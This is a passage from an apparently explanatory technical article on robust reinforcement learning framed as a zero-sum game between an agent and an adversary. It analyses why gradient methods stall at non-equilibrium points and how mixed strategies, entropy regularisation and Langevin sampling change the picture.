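The trial step lets each player anticipate the opponent's next move. On a circular path, the gradient slightly further along the circle points slightly more towards the centre, so the real step moves inward. Near the origin of the polynomial game, each extragradient update multiplies the squared distance from the origin, θ² + ω², by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so the squared distance halves about every 70 steps.

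In the plots that accompany Theorem 1, extragradient tends to do better than gradient descent-ascent when both start close to the equilibrium. When they start far away, both end on the curve where the gradients vanish. Extragradient's trial step does not help there, because the trial step and the real step both have zero length. The theorem treats the two methods together because they approach the same continuous path as the step size shrinks.

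### Changing the learning rates

The agent in the first polynomial game ends up at its worst point because the adversary pushes harder, so one might try to give the agent larger steps. Suppose the agent's learning rate is c times the adversary's. The conserved quantity becomes θ² + cω², and the circles become ellipses. The part of the curve that attracts the players is the part where

|θ| > (c/4)^¼.

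With equal rates, the boundary is at |θ| = 0.71. It moves to 1.22 with c = 9, which is the ratio between the two players' gradient weights in an NR-MDP with α = 0.1. The attracting part shrinks as c increases and disappears at c = 64, but only because θ cannot exceed 2.

The same change makes the sign-reversed game worse. In that game, the curve attracts exactly where it repels in the original game, at |θ| below (c/4)^¼. A faster agent is more likely to escape its own minimum, but it is also more likely to hold the adversary at the adversary's worst point. No ratio of learning rates keeps the curve from attracting in both games, and someone training two neural networks does not know which situation they are in.

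At the other extreme is an adversary that learns perfectly, computing its best response before every step of the agent. For a given θ, the adversary can set the product θω to any value between −2|θ| and 2|θ|. The agent's worst-case payoff in the original game is therefore

4θ² − 2|θ| if |θ| ≤ 0.25, and
−0.25 if |θ| > 0.25.

The agent's best choice is θ = 0, where its worst-case payoff is 0. But the worst-case payoff is flat over seven eighths of the agent's range. An agent that starts at θ = 1 gets −0.25, as it would at θ = 0.9 or 1.1, so it has no gradient to follow towards the narrow peak at 0. Only an agent that starts within 0.25 of the equilibrium gets a useful signal. Training the adversary for longer between the agent's updates would therefore not fix the failure, which isn't simply due to a badly trained adversary or to simultaneous moves.

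### Newton steps and adaptive step sizes

In practice, people seldom train neural networks with plain gradient steps. Theorem 2 of Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore considers a method with perfect information about curvature. Each player divides its gradient by the second derivative of f with respect to its own parameter. In the first polynomial game, these second derivatives are 2ω² and 2θ², which gives

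dθ/dt = θ − 1/(2ω)
dω/dt = −ω + 1/(2θ).

The rate of change of the product is then

d(θω)/dt = (θω − ½) + (−θω + ½) = 0.

The product θω stays at its starting value. Since the product is 0 at the equilibrium, gradient descent-ascent cannot reach the equilibrium from a start where it is non-zero. The payoff depends only on the product, so it stays constant too, as the agent's and the adversary's updates cancel exactly. From (1, 1), for instance, θ grows and ω shrinks with θω = 1 until θ reaches its limit of 2. The adversary then continues alone and ends on the curve at (2, 0.25).

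In the version of Newton's method in Theorem 2, the agent moves away from its minimum, as a maximising player should. The textbook version instead moves toward the nearest stationary point, whatever its type. That would be worse here, because it would send both players straight to the curve from starting points with a positive product.

Kamalaruban and colleagues present the theorem as a test of whether adaptive step sizes could rescue the gradient methods. But popular adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp use a simpler rule, dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size so that every parameter moves at a similar speed. In the extreme case, each player uses only the sign of its gradient. Then |θ| + |ω| stays constant, and the circles become diamonds. Starting points with |θ| + |ω| above about 1.41 end on the curve, and the others go round the equilibrium. For example,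 a start at (1, 1) ends at (1.71, 0.29). The theorem's practical conclusion therefore also holds for this kind of adaptivity, but for a different reason from the one in the proof.

### Do the traps multiply with dimension?

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more. Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that a gradient method succeeds only if it starts close enough to the equilibrium in every direction, so its chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of directions that behave like the polynomial.

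The arithmetic is right if the directions are independent. Suppose the payoff is a sum of d copies of the polynomial, each with its own pair of numbers, and every pair starts uniformly at random in the square. With small extragradient steps, each pair avoids the curve with probability about π/16, or 0.196. With ten pairs, all of them avoid it in about one run in twelve million.

The result depends heavily on where the runs start. If every number starts between −0.7 and 0.7 instead, every pair has r² below 1, so extragradient succeeds however many pairs there are. Neural networks usually start with small random weights, but nobody knows where the equilibrium lies relative to those weights.

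Independence is an even stronger assumption. Changing one weight in a policy network alters the effect of many others, so the game does not separate into small games that the players can win or lose one at a time. Kamalaruban and colleagues justify the separation by saying that methods in practice rarely use more than second-order information, so a quadratic approximation of J is enough. But their polynomial has degree four. If the parameters are unbounded, the stationary points of a quadratic, if there are any, form a single point, line or higher-dimensional flat surface, so a quadratic could not have both an isolated equilibrium and a separate curve of traps.

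They did not test the claim on games of increasing dimension. Daskalakis and Panageas ran one relevant experiment, using a random polynomial in ten variables, five for each player, built to have a local saddle point at the origin. From 10,000 random starts between −5 and 5 in each variable, gradient descent-ascent reached that saddle point 79.3 per cent of the time. One function built to contain a good saddle point cannot refute a claim about bad directions, but the result does show that ten dimensions alone do not prevent gradient descent-ascent from reaching such a point.

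### Which points attract in general

Daskalakis and Panageas asked which stationary points gradient descent-ascent can converge to in any smooth game, not just the polynomial game. Close to a stationary point, each update approximately multiplies the players' displacement from the point by a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues determine whether the displacement grows or shrinks. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the displacement shrinks to zero and the players converge to the point. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, the point is unstable.

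With a small enough step size, gradient descent-ascent provably converges to unstable points only from a set of starting points with zero volume, so a random start avoids them with probability 1. In the polynomial game, this rules out the half of the curve where |ω| is larger than |θ|, but not the other half.

The more important question is whether the stable points are the desirable ones. Local saddle points are stable under small steps, apart from borderline cases such as the outward spiral in matching pennies. But the converse fails. With the signs changed so that the agent maximises, their counterexample is

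J(θ, ω) = θ²/8 + ω²/2 − 0.6θω.

Gradient descent-ascent converges to (0, 0) from every starting point, even though θ = 0 minimizes the agent's payoff J(θ, 0) = θ²/8.

This happens because the adversary reacts quickly. Its best response to a given θ is ω = 0.6θ, and substituting this into J gives −0.055θ². The agent would gain by moving away from (0, 0) if the adversary stayed still, but it loses once the adversary responds. So (0, 0) is the solution of max_θ min_ω J, the robust training problem, even though it is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. An agent stuck there has the best worst-case payoff a fixed policy can achieve.

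So a stop that is not a saddle point isn't always a failure. The curve θω = 0.5 is a bad place to stop because the agent's worst-case payoff is −0.25 there and would be 0 elsewhere. An experimenter can't tell bad stops from harmless ones by looking at the gradients or at exploitability, which is positive in both cases, and would have to compare the agent's worst-case return with other agents'.

Daskalakis and Panageas also studied optimistic gradient descent-ascent, a relative of extragradient that steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They proved that, for small steps, every point that is stable under the ordinary method is also stable under the optimistic one, and that the optimistic method has additional stable points. This helps in matching pennies, where the additional point is the equilibrium. It can also add traps. They constructed a two-variable function with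 several stationary points, only one of which was a local saddle point, and ran both methods from 10,000 random starts:

| Where the run ended | Gradient descent-ascent | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| The local saddle point | 78% | 35.4% |
| A stationary point stable under both methods, not a saddle | 19% | 29% |
| A stationary point stable only under the optimistic method, not a saddle | 0% | 25.8% |
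| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

In the ten-variable experiment, the ranking of the two methods was reversed, and the optimistic version reached the planted saddle point from 87 per cent of starts. Neither method is reliably better at finding saddle points.

A more recent result seems to contradict this. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, study "follow the regularised leader", a family of methods in which each player adds up its past gradients and plays the point that best fits the total, minus a penalty. Their Proposition 2 states that if such a method with exact gradients converges, the limit is an equilibrium. They use "equilibrium" to mean a local Nash equilibrium, which would rule out traps.

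The proof shows less than that. It starts from a point that is not an equilibrium and assumes that some player could improve its payoff to first order by moving in a permitted direction. This is true if each player's payoff is concave in its own action, because a zero gradient then always marks a maximum. Without concavity, a point can satisfy the first-order condition and still be a player's minimum. Lotidis and colleagues note earlier in the paper that the condition no longer characterises local equilibria in such games, but their proof does not account for this.

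The polynomial game is a counterexample to the proposition as worded. With a squared penalty, the paper's method is the same as simultaneous gradient descent-ascent as long as the players stay inside their limits. Started at (1, 1) with small steps, it converges to a point near (1.37, 0.37), where the agent would gain from any small move. The proof's assumption fails here because the agent's payoff is convex in θ. For neural networks, where payoffs are generally not concave in the parameters, the proposition only excludes limits where a player could still improve by following its gradient.

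Two of their other results apply more directly to robust training. They prove that with persistent random noise in the gradients and a constant step size, the players converge to an equilibrium in the interior of their ranges with probability zero, because the noise keeps moving them. Players that start near an equilibrium at a corner can converge to it with high probability despite the noise, provided that every player's gradient pushes it firmly against its limits. The point a = 1, b = −1 in the squared-reward game is such a corner, so it is a very stable place for training to end. It is also a poor one, since the agent could guarantee more by flipping a coin between the two extreme actions.

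### Cycles and loops

The cycles in the polynomial game are fragile, since a small change to the algorithm turns them into spirals. Other cycles attract. Take

J(θ, ω) = θω + θ²/2 − θ⁴/4.

The gradient dynamics are dθ/dt = ω + θ − θ³ and dω/dt = −θ. After rescaling, this is the van der Pol oscillator. The only stationary point, (0, 0), is unstable, and all other starting points lead to the same closed loop. Reducing the learning rate does not help, because the loop is a property of the continuous dynamics. The loop attracts the players but contains no stationary point, which makes it what Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher call a spurious non-critical set in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020).

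Soleymani and colleagues studied a different kind of loop, made up entirely of stationary points. They asked whether any update rule could guarantee convergence to the set of all first-order stationary points from every starting point. They constructed a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player chooses a point in a three-dimensional cube. One player's payoff includes the squared distance between the two points, which the opponent minimises by choosing the same point. The stationary points form a closed path along six edges of the cube, where both players choose the same point, plus one isolated point at the centre.

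They prove by a topological argument that no continuous, deterministic update rule that leaves every stationary point fixed can make this whole set a stable global attractor. The path is the rim of a disc in the space of all strategies. If the rule drew every starting point close to the stationary set, it would carry the whole disc into a thin tube around the path while leaving the rim in place. But no disc inside such a tube can have the path as its rim, just as a sheet stretched across a ring must cover the hole.

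The result covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and momentum methods, including versions with changing step sizes. It also holds for games that differ slightly from the constructed one, so it does not depend on an exact choice of coefficients. It does not cover randomized methods, or methods that aim for one selected stationary point instead of the whole set.

However, the theorem is about stationary points, and none of those in this game is a local saddle point. On every edge of the path, the gradient is zero only because the two players are in the same place. The player that benefits from distance could gain by moving slightly along the edge, because its payoff rises with the square of the distance. The centre fails to be a local saddle point for a similar reason. The barrier therefore shows that no proof of global convergence to stationary points can rely on a single measure of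 progress that falls at every step. Since this game has no pure equilibrium, the barrier doesn't show that a method would miss one.

### From polynomials to control tasks

Two of the four anonymous NeurIPS reviewers of Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper doubted that the polynomials have much to do with reinforcement learning. One called the discussion marginal to training robust policies, and the other found the functions "too stylized". A third thought the example illustrated the point well. Kamalaruban and colleagues formally connect the polynomials to reinforcement learning by treating each one as the reward of a problem with one state, in which the agent's action is θ and the adversary's is ω. This doesn't establish whether a problem with states that change over time has the same traps.

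Linear-quadratic tasks are a standard test case in engineering because they involve real dynamics but still allow exact calculation. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose a cart starts at position x = 1 and should return to 0 with a low total cost. An action u moves the cart from x to x + u, and each step adds x² + u² to the cost. A linear policy plays u = −kx, where the gain k determines how strongly the agent corrects the error.

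Now turn this into an NR-MDP with α = 0.1 and an adversary that plays −mx. The cart receives the blended action −Kx, where K = 0.9k + 0.1m, and the total cost over all steps is

C(K) = (1 + K²)/(2K − K²) for K between 0 and 2.

The cost C has a single minimum of 1.618 at K = 0.618, which is the best controller for the undisturbed task. The agent is trained to reduce C and the adversary to increase it. Both gradients are multiples of the slope of C at K, so they are both zero on the line 0.9k + 0.1m = 0.618 and nonzero everywhere else. C is at its minimum on this line, which is the worst outcome for the adversary, as in the sign-reversed polynomial.

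Training moves toward the line. With equal learning rates, K moves downhill on C at 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8 times the speed it would have if the agent had full control. From k = 0.3 and m = 0, for example, training approaches k = 0.69 and m = −0.04. There, the two policies together control the cart as well as the best undisturbed controller would, so the adversary does no harm, and its gradient is zero.

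A new adversary that can choose any m between −3 and 3 can raise the cost to about 2.04. An agent with k = 0.73 would have limited the cost to about 1.92 against the same adversaries. The difference is small in this task, but training found the agent that best compensates for one particular adversary instead of a more robust agent.

Better tuning also could not find a pure equilibrium, because none exists. The agent can improve its policy unless K = 0.618, and at that value the adversary can always gain by moving in at least one direction. The adversary would have to choose at random between policies to stop the agent from compensating.

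Speeding up the adversary does not help either. If its learning rate is more than 81 times the agent's, the line repels instead, and K drifts away from 0.618 until the adversary reaches its limit or the cart becomes unstable. In the squared-reward game, the line where the blended action is zero repels the players below the same threshold and attracts them above it, which leaves the agent with a reward of 0. This is one way a faster adversary could drive training to a poor solution for the agent, as Tessler and colleagues suspected in their reversed-ratio experiment.

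The cart has one state variable and each player has one parameter, so the calculation doesn't show how often a walking robot's networks get stuck. It does answer the narrower objection, because the trap arises from ordinary control dynamics and the NR-MDP's own blending rule. Results on larger linear-quadratic games are discouraging. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry titled "Policy-gradient algorithms have no guarantees of convergence in linear quadratic games".

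## From one policy to a distribution over policies

The cart task has no pure equilibrium because the agent can always compensate for an adversary that commits to one policy. It has an equilibrium if the adversary picks its policy at random. Suppose that before each run the adversary picks m = −3 with probability 0.37 and m = 3 with probability 0.63. The agent's best reply is k = 0.73. Both of the adversary's choices then give a cost of about 1.92, and no other m between −3 and 3 gives a higher one. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, and only the adversary has to randomise.

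Kamalaruban and colleagues apply this idea to robust training. They look for a probability distribution p over the agent's parameters θ and a distribution q over the adversary's parameters ω. The objective is

max_p min_q F(p, q), where F(p, q) = E_{θ∼p} E_{ω∼q} [J(θ, ω)].

Each player draws its parameters independently, and F is the average return over both draws. A single policy is the special case where p puts all its probability on one θ, so the best distribution guarantees at least as much return as the best single policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues stress that their aim is more stable training, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

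### Linearity and existence

If each player had only a few policies, J would be a table of returns, and F would be the average of its entries weighted by the two players' probabilities. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018) worked out the continuous version in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, for pairs of networks in which one produces fake data and the other tries to detect it. They point out that the problem is the same, except that the table has infinitely many rows and columns.

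In both cases, F is linear in each distribution. If the agent uses p with probability 1 − t and another distribution p′ with probability t, then

F((1 − t)p + tp′, q) = (1 − t)F(p, q) + tF(p′, q).

This is true however irregular J is, because the expectation only averages its values. It also means that a player always has a best response that is a single policy, since an average of returns cannot exceed the largest of them. An experimenter can therefore test a distribution over agents by training one new adversary against agents drawn at random from it.

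Glicksberg's theorem (1952), as applied in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020), guarantees a mixed equilibrium when J is continuous and each player's set of parameters is compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Without such conditions, a continuous game may have neither a pure nor a mixed equilibrium, according to *Large deviations for interacting particle dynamics for finding mixed equilibria* (2022). For example, let each player choose any real number, and let J(θ, ω) = tanh(θ − ω), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as θ − ω increases. The agent can improve on any distribution by adding 1 to every θ, so no equilibrium exists.

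Limiting the size of a neural network's weights makes the parameter sets compact. Continuity is usually plausible but not certain. Many simulators end an episode when a robot's torso drops below a set height, so a tiny change in the weights can sometimes make the return jump.

If an equilibrium (p*, q*) exists, the order of max and min doesn't matter. Let V be its payoff. The agent can guarantee itself at least V by playing p*, so max-min is at least V. The adversary can hold the agent to at most V by playing q*, so min-max is at most V. Max-min never exceeds min-max, so both equal V. Either player could therefore announce its equilibrium distribution in advance without losing anything, as long as it kept the actual draw secret.

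### The polynomial game with a distribution

In the game f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω, gradient methods stop on the curve θω = 0.5, where the agent gets −0.25. Suppose the agent instead draws θ from a distribution with mean m and variance v. The average of θ² is then m² + v, so the expected payoff against a fixed ω is

(m² + v)ω² − mω.

The adversary's best reply is ω = m / (2(m² + v)). If this lies between −2 and 2, the agent's worst-case payoff is

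−m² / (4(m² + v)).

For a given non-zero mean, more variance helps the agent. The following distributions all have mean 1:

| Agent's distribution | Variance | Adversary's best ω | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always θ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| θ = 0 or 2, with equal probability | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| θ = 2 with probability ¾, −2 with probability ¼ | 3 | 0.125 | −0.0625 |

An agent at θ = 1 can't improve by following the gradient, but it can improve by spreading probability over more than one policy. Against ω = 0.5, the payoff of any policy θ′ is −0.25 + (θ′ − 1)²/4. The slope is zero at θ′ = 1, even though every other policy has a higher payoff. If the agent moves 10 per cent of its probability from θ = 1 to θ = 0, its worst-case payoff rises from −0.25 to −0.225, even after the adversary adjusts.

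The same holds in any game of this kind, because the worst-case return of a distribution is the minimum of linear functions of p and is therefore concave. A concave function has no plateau or local maximum below its global maximum. Over single policies, by contrast, this game's worst-case payoff is flat across most of the range.

Kamalaruban and colleagues correctly state that the pure equilibrium of this game is (0, 0), but they are wrong that the mixed equilibrium is the same. If ω = 0, the payoff is 0 whatever the agent does. If the agent's distribution has mean zero, the expected payoff is vω², which the adversary cannot reduce below 0. So every mean-zero distribution paired with ω = 0 is an equilibrium, including a coin flip between −2 and 2.

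There are no other equilibria. If the agent's mean were not zero, the adversary could force a negative payoff. If the adversary ever played anything but 0, either θ = 2 or θ = −2 would give the agent a positive payoff. In the sign-reversed game the roles swap, so the agent has to play 0 and the adversary can use any mean-zero distribution.

In experiments on the polynomial, an agent's distance from θ = 0 therefore does not show whether it is playing an equilibrium distribution. Only the distribution as a whole protects the agent. An agent that flips a coin between −2 and 2 has a worst-case payoff of 0. If a designer flips the coin once, gets 2 and keeps that policy, an adversary that finds out can force a payoff of −0.25.

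### Why the objective has no bad local equilibria

Suppose the agent's distribution p is not a best response to the adversary's distribution q. Then some policy θ′ earns more against q than p does on average. If the agent moves a small probability t to θ′, its payoff rises by t times the difference, because expected payoff is linear in p. The same argument applies to the adversary. So if neither player can gain by shifting a little probability, neither can gain by any larger change, and the pair is a global mixed equilibrium.

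In the squared-reward game at α = 0.1, for example, the local saddle point at a = 1 and b = −1 isn't an equilibrium of any kind when the players can choose distributions, because the agent could gain 0.0036 by moving 1 per cent of its probability to a = −1.

Gradient steps on a single policy cannot make this change, because they move all of the probability a short distance and the improvement requires moving a little of it a long way. The reward falls to zero between a = 1 and a = −1, so the agent would have to pass through actions with lower rewards before reaching the better one.

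The absence of bad local equilibria also doesn't guarantee that training converges. F has the same linear structure as matching pennies, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards even though the only equilibrium is a good one. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample by Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien in which noisy gradient dynamics on whole distributions oscillate instead of settling.

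### When a few policies stand in for a distribution

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution over thousands of network weights. One approximation is to keep several copies of the agent, each with its own parameters, and choose among them with equal probability. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that copies updated with plain gradient steps can collapse to a stationary point that is not a mixed equilibrium.

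The squared-reward game shows how this happens. Suppose the agent has four copies, each starting at a random action. Copies that start well above zero move to 1, and copies that start well below zero move to −1. After that, the gradient doesn't move any copy to the other side.

| Where the agent's four copies end | Agent's worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| All at 1 | 0.64 |
| Three at 1 and one at −1 | 0.73 |
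| Two at 1 and two at −1 | 0.81 |
| All replaced by the average of two at 1 and two at −1 | 0 |

Only the even split is an equilibrium strategy. If each copy is equally likely to end on either side, the even split occurs in 6 of 16 cases. More copies would usually give a more balanced split, but each copy of a neural network uses memory and computation.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore also study a method that gives each copy a weight, the probability of choosing it. After every step, the method multiplies each weight by the exponential of a step size times that copy's payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Hsieh and colleagues apply the same rule to entire distributions. With three copies at 1 and one at −1, the copy at −1 earns more against b = −1, so it gains weight without any copy crossing the valley. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe this as letting probability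 "teleport" from bad strategies to better ones.

Changing the weights can only move probability to policies that some copy already represents, so it is not enough on its own. If all four copies are at 1, changing their weights does nothing. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the methods on random polynomial games whose players choose points on a sphere. In low dimensions, changing only the weights did about as well as changing both weights and positions. In high dimensions it did much worse, while the methods that moved the copies still performed well.

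However, copies can sometimes escape a point where a single policy gets stuck. In the polynomial game started at (1, 1), one agent stops near θ = 1.37. If two copies instead start just either side of θ = 1, against a single adversary at ω = 1, the gradients push them apart because the agent's payoff curves upwards in θ. With very small steps, and without needing any noise after the start, they end near 1.41 and −1.41 with ω = 0, which is a mixed equilibrium. In the sign-reversed game, the agent's copies merge, and the adversary needs a second copy instead. So a few copies can be enough to escape a non-equilibrium stationary point, where the payoff curves upwards, but not a local saddle point like the one at a = 1 and b = −1.

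Hsieh and colleagues simplify further to save memory and computation, replacing each distribution with samples from it and then summarising a batch of samples by its mean. The algorithm of Kamalaruban and colleagues likewise keeps one current θ and one current ω, along with running averages, and returns a single policy for each player. Averaging does little harm if the good policies lie close together, but otherwise the average can be worse than any of them. In the squared-reward game, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, which guarantees nothing. Similarly, if one network steers a car to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, a network with their average weights may drive straight into it.

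This difference between the objective and its approximation is easy to overlook. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) train a drone to avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its satellite position. Their first training stage uses the mixed objective with an action adversary. They write that solving this objective can trap the solution at a local saddle point, so they add noise to the gradients.

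This claim is wrong for the mixed objective, because a small shift of probability always improves on anything short of a global equilibrium. But it is reasonable for the algorithm of Panda and colleagues. Without noise, that algorithm can stall like any other gradient method on J, because it keeps one θ, one ω and their running averages.

A related paper on drones, *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), also adds noise "to avoid the saddle points" while seeking the mixed equilibrium. The wording is confusing because a mixed equilibrium is itself a saddle point of F. The points to avoid are local saddle points and non-equilibrium stationary points of J, the payoff for single policies.

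### Randomising once or at every step

J is the return of a whole episode, so in the mixed objective the agent draws θ once at the start and keeps it until the end. A stochastic policy instead draws a new action at every step. The two are equivalent in a one-step game, but an adversary with memory can tell them apart over a longer episode.

Suppose the players repeat the squared-reward game many times with α = 0.1, and the agent flips a coin before the first round to choose between "always 1" and "always −1". If the adversary plays the same b in every round, the agent earns an expected 0.81 + 0.01b² per round. But an adversary with memory can play 0 in the first round, see the agent's action, and play the opposite action from then on. The agent then earns 0.81 in the first round and 0.64 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weighted average is about 0.642, barely more than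 the 0.64 that a fixed action guarantees. If the agent instead flips a new coin in every round, the adversary can't predict its next action from its past ones, and the agent still guarantees an expected 0.81 per round.

More generally, an adversary that knows p can rule out every θ that would have acted differently from what it has seen. When the policies are deterministic, a single observed action may rule out most of them. The adversary doesn't need memory if the state contains the same information. For example, a car that has started to pass an obstacle on the left is already left of centre, and an adversary that sees only the current position can respond to that.

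A new draw at every step is not always better. A car that chose between left and right with equal probability at each moment would go roughly straight ahead and hit the obstacle. It should randomise once, when it reaches the obstacle, and then keep to that choice. A stochastic policy that depends on the state can do this by choosing at random when the car is in the centre and continuing left when the car is already on the left.

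The guarantee of a mixed equilibrium therefore covers only the kind of adversary included in the game, here a policy that responds to the current state and whose parameters are fixed before the episode. This is enough for many physical disturbances, since a heavier limb or a slippery floor does not depend on which policy the robot has drawn, but not for a human attacker who can watch the robot for a while before interfering.

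### Adding entropy

Instead of solving the mixed game exactly, many methods solve a version that rewards each player for spreading out its distribution. The usual measure of spread is the entropy H(p) = −∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues take this approach for two players, and *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) extends it to larger numbers. With two players, the payoff becomes

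F_τ(p, q) = F(p, q) + τH(p) − τH(q).

The temperature τ > 0 sets the weight on entropy. The agent still maximises the objective and the adversary still minimises it, so the adversary also gains from its own entropy.

The best response now has an explicit formula. Hold q fixed, and let U(θ) be the expected return of policy θ against q. Adding a little probability at θ changes the agent's payoff at the rate

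U(θ) − τ log p(θ) − τ.

At the optimum, this rate has to be the same for every θ, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from a policy with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p gives

p(θ) = exp(U(θ)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. By the same argument, q(ω) is proportional to exp(−W(ω)/τ), where W(ω) is the agent's expected return against ω when the agent draws from p.

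Suppose one policy earns 10 points more than another. With τ = 5, the better policy's probability density is e² (about 7.4) times as high as the other's. With τ = 1, it is about 22,000 times as high. Seo and colleagues mention an economic interpretation in which the entropy term represents bounded rationality, meaning that players choose better strategies more often, but not always.

In the regularised game, each distribution depends on the other, and an equilibrium is a pair that satisfies both formulas. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that exactly one such pair exists if J is continuous and the parameter sets are compact. Existence follows from a fixed-point theorem, because a small change in one player's distribution causes only a small change in the other's best response. The equilibrium is unique because, in a zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with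 the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. If (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂) were both equilibria, then p₁ and p₂ would both be best responses to q₂. But each distribution has only one best response under the formula, so p₁ = p₂, and likewise q₁ = q₂.

### What the entropy term distorts

The regularised equilibrium gives every policy some probability, however bad. In the squared-reward game with α = 0.1, the agent's density is proportional to exp(0.81a²/τ). It peaks at −1 and 1 but is also positive at the poor actions between them.

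| Temperature τ | Agent's worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Exact mixed equilibrium | 0.81 |

At τ = 1, the agent would be better off with a single fixed action, which guarantees 0.64.

The average loss of return grows with the number of parameters. Suppose the return falls off quadratically in each of d parameters near the best policy. At temperature τ, the density is then approximately a bell curve around that policy, and the average loss is dτ/2, however steep the peak is. For a network with 5,000 parameters, keeping the loss below 10 points requires a temperature below 0.004.

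Domingo-Enrich and colleagues have a general bound with the same dependence on size. The regularised equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε in the original game if

1/τ ≥ (4/ε) log[2(2K/ε − 1)(1 − V)/V].

Here K is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and V is a lower bound on the volume of a small ball in the parameter space, whose radius shrinks with ε. The ball's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, so the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to that number, which lowers the permitted temperature. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that a low temperature can make convergence very slow or prevent it.

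Entropy also selects among equilibria when there are several. In the polynomial game, the regularised equilibrium is symmetric around zero, so the agent's density is proportional to exp(θ²E[ω²]/τ). As the temperature τ falls, the adversary concentrates around ω = 0 and E[ω²] shrinks in proportion to τ, so E[ω²]/τ approaches a constant, about 0.28. The agent's distribution therefore stays spread over the whole range from −2 to 2, and is about three times as dense at the ends as in the middle. A perfect sampler would therefore often draw θ far from 0, which Kamalaruban and colleagues give as the only equilibrium value.

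Another distortion is specific to neural networks. The entropy term measures spread over weights, not behaviour. If many settings of the weights produce the same gait, that gait therefore receives more probability than an equally good one that few settings produce. A broad region of mediocre policies can even receive more total probability than a narrow peak of excellent ones.

The formula for p also fails if the weights are unbounded. When rewards are bounded, discounted returns are bounded too, so exp(U(θ)/τ) never falls below some positive number. Its integral over an unbounded range of weights is infinite, so it cannot be normalized into a probability density. The agent could always increase its entropy by spreading its distribution over a wider range of weights. Restricting the weights to a bounded region or subtracting a penalty proportional to their squared norm from the return restores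 the equilibrium, although the penalty also changes which policies count as good.

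## Langevin training step by step

To search over distributions, an algorithm needs a way to draw policies from a density that it can evaluate only through gradients. Langevin dynamics does this by adding random noise to gradient steps. Suppose the adversary's distribution is fixed, and let U(θ) be the expected return of policy θ against it. One Langevin step for the agent is

θ ← θ + η ∇U(θ) + √(2η) ε ξ,

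where η is the step size, ε is the noise level and ξ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each parameter. The adversary takes the same kind of step with the sign of the gradient reversed.

After many small steps, θ visits each region with a frequency proportional to exp(U(θ)/ε²). This distribution is the agent's best response in the entropy-regularised game with temperature τ = ε². Kamalaruban and colleagues call ε the temperature, but the density depends on ε², so a noise level of 0.01 means a temperature of 0.0001.

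The square root in the noise term keeps the balance between gradient and noise the same for every small step size. Over n steps, the gradient terms add up to a total proportional to nη, while the noise terms partly cancel, so their sum grows like √(nη). Halving η and doubling n changes neither total. If the noise were multiplied by η instead of √(2η), it would vanish as the steps shrank, leaving ordinary gradient ascent.

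For example, let U(θ) = −θ²/2 and ε = 1, so that the exact density is a bell curve with variance 1. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9 and adds noise with variance 0.2. The variance of θ settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. With η = 0.01, it settles at about 1.005. A smaller η gives more accurate samples of the density but takes more steps to cover it.

Welling and Teh introduced the stochastic version, SGLD, in 2011. It estimates the gradient from a small batch of data instead of computing it exactly. The estimation error also adds noise, but this becomes negligible next to the noise added deliberately if ε is fixed and η is small enough.

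Even with noise, the sampler rarely crosses a valley in the reward that is deep relative to the temperature. In the squared-reward game with α = 0.1, when the adversary plays b = −1, the bottom of the valley between a = 1 and a = −1 is 0.64 below the reward at a = 1. At temperature 0.1, the density there is e^−6.4 times the density at a = 1, or about one six-hundredth. At temperature 0.01, which is around what an accurate equilibrium strategy needs in this game, the ratio is e^−64, and the sampler would practically never cross.

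### From distributions to a practical algorithm

A Langevin sampler can find one player's response to a fixed opponent, but in training the opponent changes too. Hsieh and colleagues start from their exponential reweighting of whole distributions, known as entropic mirror descent. With a step size of 1, the agent's distribution after round t is

p_{t+1}(θ) ∝ p_t(θ) exp(U_t(θ)),

where U_t(θ) is the expected return of θ against the adversary's distribution in round t. If p₁ is uniform, repeating the rule gives

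p_T(θ) ∝ exp(U₁(θ) + U₂(θ) + … + U_{T−1}(θ)).

A policy's density therefore depends on its total return against all past versions of the adversary. If one policy earns 0.1 more than another in each of 100 rounds, its density ends up e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high. The method returns the average of the distributions from all rounds, which provably approaches a mixed equilibrium.

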